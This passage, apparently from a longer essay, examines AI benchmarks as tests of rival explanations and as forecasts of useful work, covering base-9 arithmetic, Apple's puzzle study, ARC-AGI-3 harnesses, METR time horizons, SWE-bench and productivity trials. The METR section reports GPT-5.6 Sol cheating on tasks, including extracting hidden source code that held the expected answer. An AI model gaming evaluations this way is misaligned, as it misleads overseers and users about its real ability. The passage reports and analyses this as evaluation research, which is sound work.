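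They might still find a test that both accept. A host could introduce each guest to several strangers, one of whom has the same name as a person the guest has already said she dislikes. If the delay and the number of later introductions are the same for every name, a theory of painful associations gives a reason to expect guests to forget that name more often than the others, but interference does not. The Freudian might still refuse the test, arguing that nobody can know in advance which names are unconsciously painful. Unless they can agree on another test, Gergen would be right about this dispute, because there would be no result that both sides accept as evidence against either theory.

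## Artificial benchmarks as tests of rival explanations of AI performance

A language model learns to predict what comes next in text by training on enormous quantities of it. When it adds two numbers correctly, it may be following a general procedure for addition or reproducing patterns from similar sums in its training data. Both explanations predict that it will do well on familiar sums. To test between them, AI researchers need a task on which their predictions differ, so they usually alter a familiar task or invent an unfamiliar one. Chow's preference for artificial tests suits AI better than psychology, because whatever is common in ordinary life is usually common in the training data too.

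### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed a condition in each of eleven tasks so that the same method would give different answers. In the simplest task, models added two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. The left-hand column then counts nines, so 35 + 46 makes 82 instead of 81. Adding 5 and 6 gives eleven, which is one nine and two, so the 1 is carried and added to 3 and 4 to make 8. Anyone who understands carrying can do this after a short explanation, but someone who has only memorized sums in base 10 will answer 81.

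A model might answer wrongly only because it had ignored the instruction about the base. Wu and colleagues therefore also asked for the number that comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, usually passed checks of this kind but did much worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones. In arithmetic, its accuracy sometimes fell from almost perfect in base 10 to almost zero in another base.

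The comparison assumes that base 9 is no harder than base 10. Wu and colleagues admit that this is disputable, for instance because sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. The best answer is that all the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so the training data probably contain far more examples of them. Familiarity therefore predicts this order, which difficulty does not obviously predict.

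The results also count against the idea that models only recite. The models beat random guessing on most of the altered tasks, and those that were better at an ordinary task were usually better at its altered version too. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can both reason and recite. Their evidence refutes the claims that models only reason or only recite, but it does not establish how much each contributes.

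Those models are now more than three years old, but researchers still use the method. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes a version by Ullman for models that interpret images. He showed them drawings that looked like the Müller-Lyer illusion, except that the lines actually differed in length. The models still reported an illusion. Difficulty is unlikely to explain this failure, because the altered question is easier than the original, since the lines that look different in length really are different.

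*The Riddle Riddle* applies the same idea to language, with questions that sound like riddles but have plain answers. For example, the familiar riddle "What has hands but cannot clap?" (a clock) might become "What has hands and can clap?" The researchers test people as well as models, which is useful because people also sometimes answer the question they were expecting.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported tests done at Apple. The researchers had noticed that models did worse on the 2025 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 ones, although people had done better on the 2025 questions. The models' training data might have included the older questions, but the researchers could not be sure. They turned to puzzles because they could make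 a puzzle harder step by step while keeping its rules the same.

| Puzzle | Task | Made harder by adding | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | Checkers | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
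| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with another's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Pairs | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Blocks | Depends on the pattern |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and compared two of them with counterparts that answer directly. They analysed 25 answers from each model on each puzzle at each size, and used a simulator to check every move. The models that answer directly did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones, but both kinds got almost nothing right beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

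Two other results made the collapse more puzzling. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote out less reasoning, even though it was well below its length limit. And when the researchers gave the model the solution algorithm for two of the puzzles, so that it only had to carry out the steps, it still failed at about the same size. They concluded that these models do not develop a general ability to reason beyond some level of complexity.

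### Impossible puzzles and unfinished answers

Some of the puzzles could not provide evidence because they were impossible to solve. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the first version of the study included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Failure on an impossible puzzle is certain under every explanation, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Lawsen (2025) pointed out the impossible puzzles in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World instructions called for the shortest solution while the simulator accepted any correct one, so the models may have been attempting a harder problem than the one the researchers marked.

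His other main objection was that the researchers had scored limits on output as failures of reasoning. A model writes text in short pieces called tokens, and it can write only a limited number of them. At about 10 tokens a move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. A model limited to 64,000 tokens could therefore list every move for 12 disks but not for the larger puzzles.

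Token limits don't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this difficulty and suggested that models stop early by choice, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". He also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. This is weak evidence of general reasoning because, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that only reproduced a program from that data would also pass.

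In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They maintained that their central finding still held. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before any output limit could matter, and most models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. If the length of the answers were the only problem, the model should have succeeded. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, although the researchers tested each size only ten times.

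Restricting River Crossing to solvable puzzles changed the results greatly. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross, one pair can return, and the cycle can repeat until everyone is across. This simple method keeps every actor with the right agent throughout and takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The model therefore sustained a repetitive solution for longer than the 127 moves that seven disks require in Tower of Hanoi, which is another reason to doubt that length alone causes the collapse. Five pairs and a boat for three allow very few solutions and no such easy pattern.

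Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs. The point at which performance collapses can therefore be specific to particular models rather than common to reasoning models in general.

### The right procedure with small errors

A model could have a general procedure but make small errors in carrying it out. Much of the argument overlooked this possibility by assuming that a model either has a general procedure or doesn't. Sternberg's critics similarly found a kind of parallel search that his experiment had not excluded. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. Its accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi will collapse as disks are added, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. It will solve the puzzle with five disks in 73 per cent of attempts (0.99³¹), with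 eight disks in 8 per cent (0.99²⁵⁵), and with ten disks almost never.

Shojaee and colleagues had some evidence against this simple version. Models normally choose their words partly at random, which might cause occasional slips. When the researchers removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake before the fiftieth move with 12. A constant rate of error would not produce that difference, which suggests that the model was not following the same procedure at both sizes.

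Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that the errors are not independent. To take the next step in a long repetitive task, a model has to attend to a few relevant tokens and disregard the rest. If it does this slightly wrongly, the errors add up over the length of the text, and it makes a mistake when their total crosses a threshold. From this and several further assumptions they derive a formula for accuracy, a, on a task of length c. It has two adjustable parameters, an error rate r and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

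a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

With an invented value of 0.0001 for r, it gives these results.

| Length of task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 6% |

Raju and Netrapalli compared their formula with three models' answers to about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, such as reversing a list. The formula fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. A curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many kinds of decline, so the fit alone does not prove their account. But it does undermine the inference that a model lacks a procedure because its performance suddenly collapses. Their account also explains why supplying the algorithm made no difference, since a model that already has the procedure gains nothing from reading it.

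Later models may show the same collapse. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine kinds of puzzle and models as recent as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It attributes collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound as each new disk doubles the length of the solution. This explanation is closer to Raju and Netrapalli's than to the idea that models merely recite.

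### Games without instructions

The Tower of Hanoi has a disadvantage as a test of whether models can handle unfamiliar problems, because its solution is widely available online. The ARC-AGI benchmarks instead use invented tasks that models should not have seen before. The third, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. People with no special training have solved all the games.

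The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. On each level, a model's score is

(human actions / model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 gets 1 per cent, even though it finished the level. The person in question is the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

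The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37 per cent at release, while ARC Prize's revised paper from April put it at 0.50 per cent. Scores have since risen rapidly, but they come from two sets of games and from different harnesses, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Unpublished | Standard | 0.50% |
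| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | Unpublished | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Unpublished | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Unpublished | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Unpublished | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Many reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. The technology site TNW also made this mistake, and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but those scores come from different games and different harnesses.

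If language models could only reproduce solutions they had already seen, Astra should have kept scoring close to zero on unpublished games. Its rise in score on the Standard harness is therefore strong evidence against that explanation, and so is the way it played. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote down the rules it had inferred, the positions of objects and its planned moves in a compact notation of its own. In the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

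ARC Prize nevertheless does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so success in them is much weaker evidence about open-ended problems.

### The same model in two harnesses

The gap between Astra's two scores provides different evidence from the rise. In the Standard harness, a model receives all the information it needs for each game but has to decide what to keep in visible notes. Its private reasoning disappears after each move. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI also objected that the harness deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and summarizes older material instead of deleting it, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

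A model could score low on ARC-AGI-3 because it cannot work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, or because it works them out and then loses them. Astra solved almost everything when the harness let it keep its earlier work, so the second explanation accounts for most of the points the same model lost on the Standard harness. Sol's results on the public games also support the second explanation, but less strongly, because OpenAI ran that test itself and Sol still scored only 38.3 per cent. These results do not establish that the models of March 2026 failed for the same reason.

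Longer reasoning does not explain the gap. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. At "none" in the Standard harness, it scored 35.2 per cent. If "none" turns off private reasoning, there was little reasoning to preserve, and most of the improvement must have come from better handling of the game's history. ARC Prize changed both how reasoning was preserved and how history was handled, so its figures cannot confirm this.

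A harness can also raise a score by supplying knowledge that the model lacks. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had built a harness, and zero on an unfamiliar game. Much of the high score was due to the people who built the harness. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet therefore rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general settings that a provider offers to all its customers. The Provider Adapter meets this condition, since OpenAI uses the same two features in its ordinary products.

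ARC Prize still considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare models from different companies, and believes that a future general intelligence should manage with notes alone. OpenAI answers that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available. In Greenwood's terms, ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to isolate the model from its provider's software, while OpenAI objects that the harness alters how the model works.

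Each side is right about a different explanation. Forced forgetting is a confound when testing the claim that a model cannot infer rules, and the Provider Adapter removes it. But the Provider Adapter would hide a model's inability to judge what it will need to remember, which the Standard harness tests.

### How training weakens the test

A task that was unfamiliar to earlier models may be familiar to later ones, even if the task has not changed. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. ARC Prize attributed the model's jump to 30.2 per cent to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* observes that Anthropic could have trained it on similar games, for example by rewarding it for exploring, discovering rules and recovering from mistakes. Anthropic has not explained the improvement, and there is no evidence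 that it used the actual test games.

Some invented probabilities show how much practice on similar games matters. Suppose a model that can learn the rules of any simple game has a 0.80 chance of a high score. A model that can handle only games close to its training data has a 0.05 chance without practice on similar games, but a 0.60 chance if it has practised on thousands of them. The last column gives the probability that a high-scoring model has the general ability, if both explanations were equally probable beforehand.

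| Practice on similar games | Chance of a high score with general ability | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio | General ability, after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% |
| Thousands of games | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 57% |
| Even chance of either | 0.80 | 0.325 | 2.5 | 71% |

The last row comes closest to describing outsiders, who seldom know what data a company used for training. Their doubt about the training data weakens the evidence even if it is unfounded. A company could remove much of this doubt by disclosing the data, just as the observer under the tree could check whether the morning had been windy.

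Practice is not necessarily cheating, because a model that has practised on thousands of games may have learned a general method of exploring them, as people do. But its high score no longer distinguishes that general method from a narrower skill, so researchers have to look for games on which the two would still lead to different results.

Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, can be used to test rival explanations of AI performance. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Its Witness score of 43.4 was statistically level with those of Kimi K3 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same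 genre, though he acknowledges that Witness results cannot establish what data Anthropic used. The poor result on that one game could also be due to chance.

Altered tasks lose their value as tests in the same way. Wu and colleagues published all their test data and the models' answers in 2023, so a new model that adds correctly in base 9 may have been trained on many similar problems. Researchers can switch to base 13 or invent another set of games, but once they publish these, developers can train on them too. A private test like Witness stays useful longer, but other researchers cannot inspect the games to check whether they are as unfamiliar as their author believes.

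## Artificial benchmarks as forecasts of useful work

A company considering an AI model to fix bugs in its software cares more about how many bugs the model will fix than about why it succeeds or fails. If the company uses a benchmark score to predict that number, it is treating the benchmark as a practical experiment, the kind that Chow thought needed ecological validity, so his defence of artificial tests does not apply. For example, a high score on the games in ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the idea that models only recite, but the company can't use it to predict what share of its bugs the model will fix.

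A task can differ from ordinary work and still test a theory, as long as the differences don't affect which theory the result favours. But if researchers use the task to forecast success at ordinary work, any difference that changes the success rate makes the forecast wrong unless they know how to correct for it.

### Tileworld

AI researchers were arguing about this long before language models. Cohen (1995), in *Ecological Validity*, a section of his textbook on experimental methods for AI, imagines a debate between two friends. Fred thinks AI programs are too complicated for simple experiments to reveal much. Abigail replies that people are complicated too, and psychologists experiment on them anyway. Cohen agrees with Abigail that complexity does not prevent control, since researchers can treat most of the factors they are not studying as noise. But he takes Fred's worry about relevance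 seriously, and calls it ecological validity.

He quotes Neisser's complaint about laboratory images that last a fraction of a second, and a similar one by Steve Hanks about Tileworld, a simulated grid where a program pushes tiles into holes. The programs Hanks discussed had at most four basic actions and complete, free information about their world. Hanks thought the results would matter only if researchers could show that they had isolated some aspect of the world, so that what they learned would still apply in more complex surroundings.

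Cohen advises starting from a research question that other people also ask. This helps researchers who want a principle, but a forecaster needs the success rate itself, or a rule for converting one success rate into another. The company has a clear question but could still pick a benchmark that doesn't answer it.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks justify what they claim to measure. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and found 2,189 articles that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the rest and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

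| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions covered contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Many researchers also used whatever items were easily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Candidates take it without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

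Their eight recommendations are to define the phenomenon, measure only that, sample items representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, check whether models have trained on the items, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Someone who wants a forecast should first check how the items were sampled and whether the benchmark was compared with a realistic setting. Most of the benchmarks lacked that comparison.

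The review has limits. When a second reviewer read 46 of the articles, agreement between reviewers was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential. It found that many authors failed to justify their benchmarks, but this does not show that the scores predict badly.

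### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to make scores easier to interpret by converting them into human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model is expected to complete half the time. They calculated it as follows:

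1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest took people a second or so and the longest about 30 hours. One asks which of four files is a shell script, and another asks for a program that converts data from one format to another, which took about 56 minutes.
2. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each. For 21 tasks they had to rely on estimates.
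3. They ran each AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools over many steps, about eight times on every task, and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. They fitted a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where p is the probability of success, t the length of the task and h the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The number β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the logarithms are to base 2, a model with a two-hour horizon and an invented β of 0.6 would have these chances.

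| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same model would reach an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon. That ratio is typical of the models Kwa and colleagues tested.

They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. The trend forecasts later results on similar tasks. Whether it also forecasts useful work depends on how closely ordinary work resembles those tasks.

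METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, because the horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance of completing each two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It would therefore be no help to a company whose bugs all resembled the tasks it always failed.

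The human times also come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. A task that counts as an hour on the benchmark might therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes.

In a note for METR (2026), one of the study's main authors adds that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Even the software estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. He trusts the trend more than any single value. This is reasonable, because a task set that happens to be too easy will raise the estimates for all models together and leave the growth rate much the same.

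Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. This is some evidence that the trend applies to messier work. But even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, and none required a model to work with other people.

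### Three horizons for one model

Scoring was a bigger problem when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

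Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a long task, solves it honestly in 6, fails honestly in 8 and cheats in 6. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 43 per cent if researchers discard those attempts (6 out of 14), and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. The task is within the model's 50 per cent horizon only if cheating counts as success. Sol's actual results varied far more than in this example.

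| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

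A company would normally count cheating as failure, because a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is useless to a customer. The figure of 11.3 hours comes closest to what the company would count as success, but only if Sol cheated as often there as it did in the test. METR thinks the rate of cheating depends partly on how it worded the instructions. If clearer instructions stopped the cheating, Sol might solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, and 11.3 hours would be too low. None of the three scorings can measure how many of those tasks Sol would solve honestly, which someone assessing what a model could do if it tried would want to know.

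METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models at software and research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, so METR's own measurement contributed little to the conclusion.

### Real problems, unreliable marking

The difficulty with scoring remains even when tasks are more realistic. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see.

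The problems in SWE-bench Verified are very natural materials, and the developers who reviewed them in 2024 had already removed many bad ones. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concludes that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had selected problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

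Some tests required details that the description did not mention. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a model that solved the problem but used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that repaired three faults.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that were hard for o3, so it overstates the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500, and the 362 problems outside that hard group may include more. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated the share at between 5 and 10 per cent. If all 82 were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84 per cent, and the best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9. The last few points separating the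 leading models were therefore little evidence of which was better at programming.

Training data caused errors in the other direction, by inflating scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a feature that the project had added in a later version.

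Tests can also accept code that project maintainers would reject. According to The Decoder, METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written contributions. METR (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. If that held generally, a model that scored 60 per cent would produce acceptable code for about 30 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. They had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, so METR does not take the result as a limit on what the models can do.

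Strict tests make a model look worse than it is, while memorized solutions and lax tests make it look better. The balance can differ between models, so these errors do not reliably cancel out. OpenAI instead recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but according to NeuronFeed, it later found serious faults in about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

### Programmers with and without AI

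A randomized trial measures usefulness more directly. In a METR study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

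The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On METR's benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete some tasks that take people more than four hours. The two results are compatible because the people who did the benchmark tasks started without knowing the project, whereas these developers knew theirs extremely well.

The trial is now out of date. METR began another in August 2025 with newer agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

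| Trial | Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI probably saved more time than this. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

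Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, 80 of them take 9.6 hours each and 20 take two hours each, so AI saves her 19 per cent of her time overall. But if she keeps those 20 out of the trial because she doesn't want to risk having to do them without AI, the researchers will measure a saving of 4 per cent.

### From code to released software

Saving time on a task does not necessarily produce more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work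 unsupervised.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by as much as 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code. If, for example, a release takes 40 hours of writing and 60 of review, and AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to about 74. The team can then release only about 35 per cent more.

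The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps.

Because developers chose when to adopt the tools, these estimates are less reliable than those from a randomized trial. The researchers checked that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption, and found no such effects for tools without AI. Counting releases could also understate the benefit, since each release may now contain more improvements. Still, even a benchmark that perfectly predicted how well models write code would not predict how much software reaches users, because that also depends on how many people are available to review it.

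### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, partly because models outperform experts on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that score well on such tests also help novices in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3.

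Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though chance could explain the difference. When the researchers combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

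The trial therefore gives good evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but it can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none. With so few successes, the researchers had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent, which was much too high for both groups.

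Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores might mislead here because experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If novices were just poor at using the models, training them better could close much of the gap without any change to the models.

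### What a good forecast would need

To forecast useful work, a benchmark's tasks would first have to be a fair sample of that work. This applies Brunswik's representative design to AI. A company could list the bugs its programmers handled last year, draw 200 at random, and test an AI model on them. It would have to keep the vague and tedious bugs in the sample and ask its programmers whether they would accept the model's fixes.

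A lifelike benchmark still needs a demonstrated link to outcomes, and an artificial one with such a link may do just as well. Suppose the company has used three models in the past. They scored 40, 60 and 80 on some public benchmark, and its programmers accepted 15, 25 and 35 per cent of their fixes. These figures lie on the line

acceptance = 0.5 × score − 5.

A new model with a score of 90 should then have 40 per cent of its fixes accepted. The company can check this prediction in a month. The benchmark could consist of puzzles, as long as the line also predicted acceptance rates for models that were not used to fit it.

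The relationship between benchmark scores and accepted fixes may not hold for long. The January note for METR points out that developers can train models on anything a computer can mark. A benchmark with automatic marking will therefore tend to overestimate performance in real work, unless its tasks are more realistic than those developers train on. If developers had trained the new model on similar puzzles, its score of 90 might correspond to 30 per cent of fixes accepted instead of 40.

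The benchmark's makers should also state which kinds of work it samples, how they scored doubtful attempts, which harness they used and the range in which its results are reliable. Reliability matters especially for work where mistakes have serious consequences. The same author estimates that measuring the length of task a model completes 99 per cent of the time would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent and appear to have no 99 per cent horizon.

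### Why realistic trials fall behind

Only studies of real work can establish the link between scores and outcomes, and these studies are slow. Participants in the biology trial spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out before the participants had finished, and the results appeared six months after the last session. By contrast, METR needs one or two weeks to measure a new model's time horizon. Building its benchmark took more than 2,500 hours of human attempts, but METR can reuse the recorded completion times for every later model.

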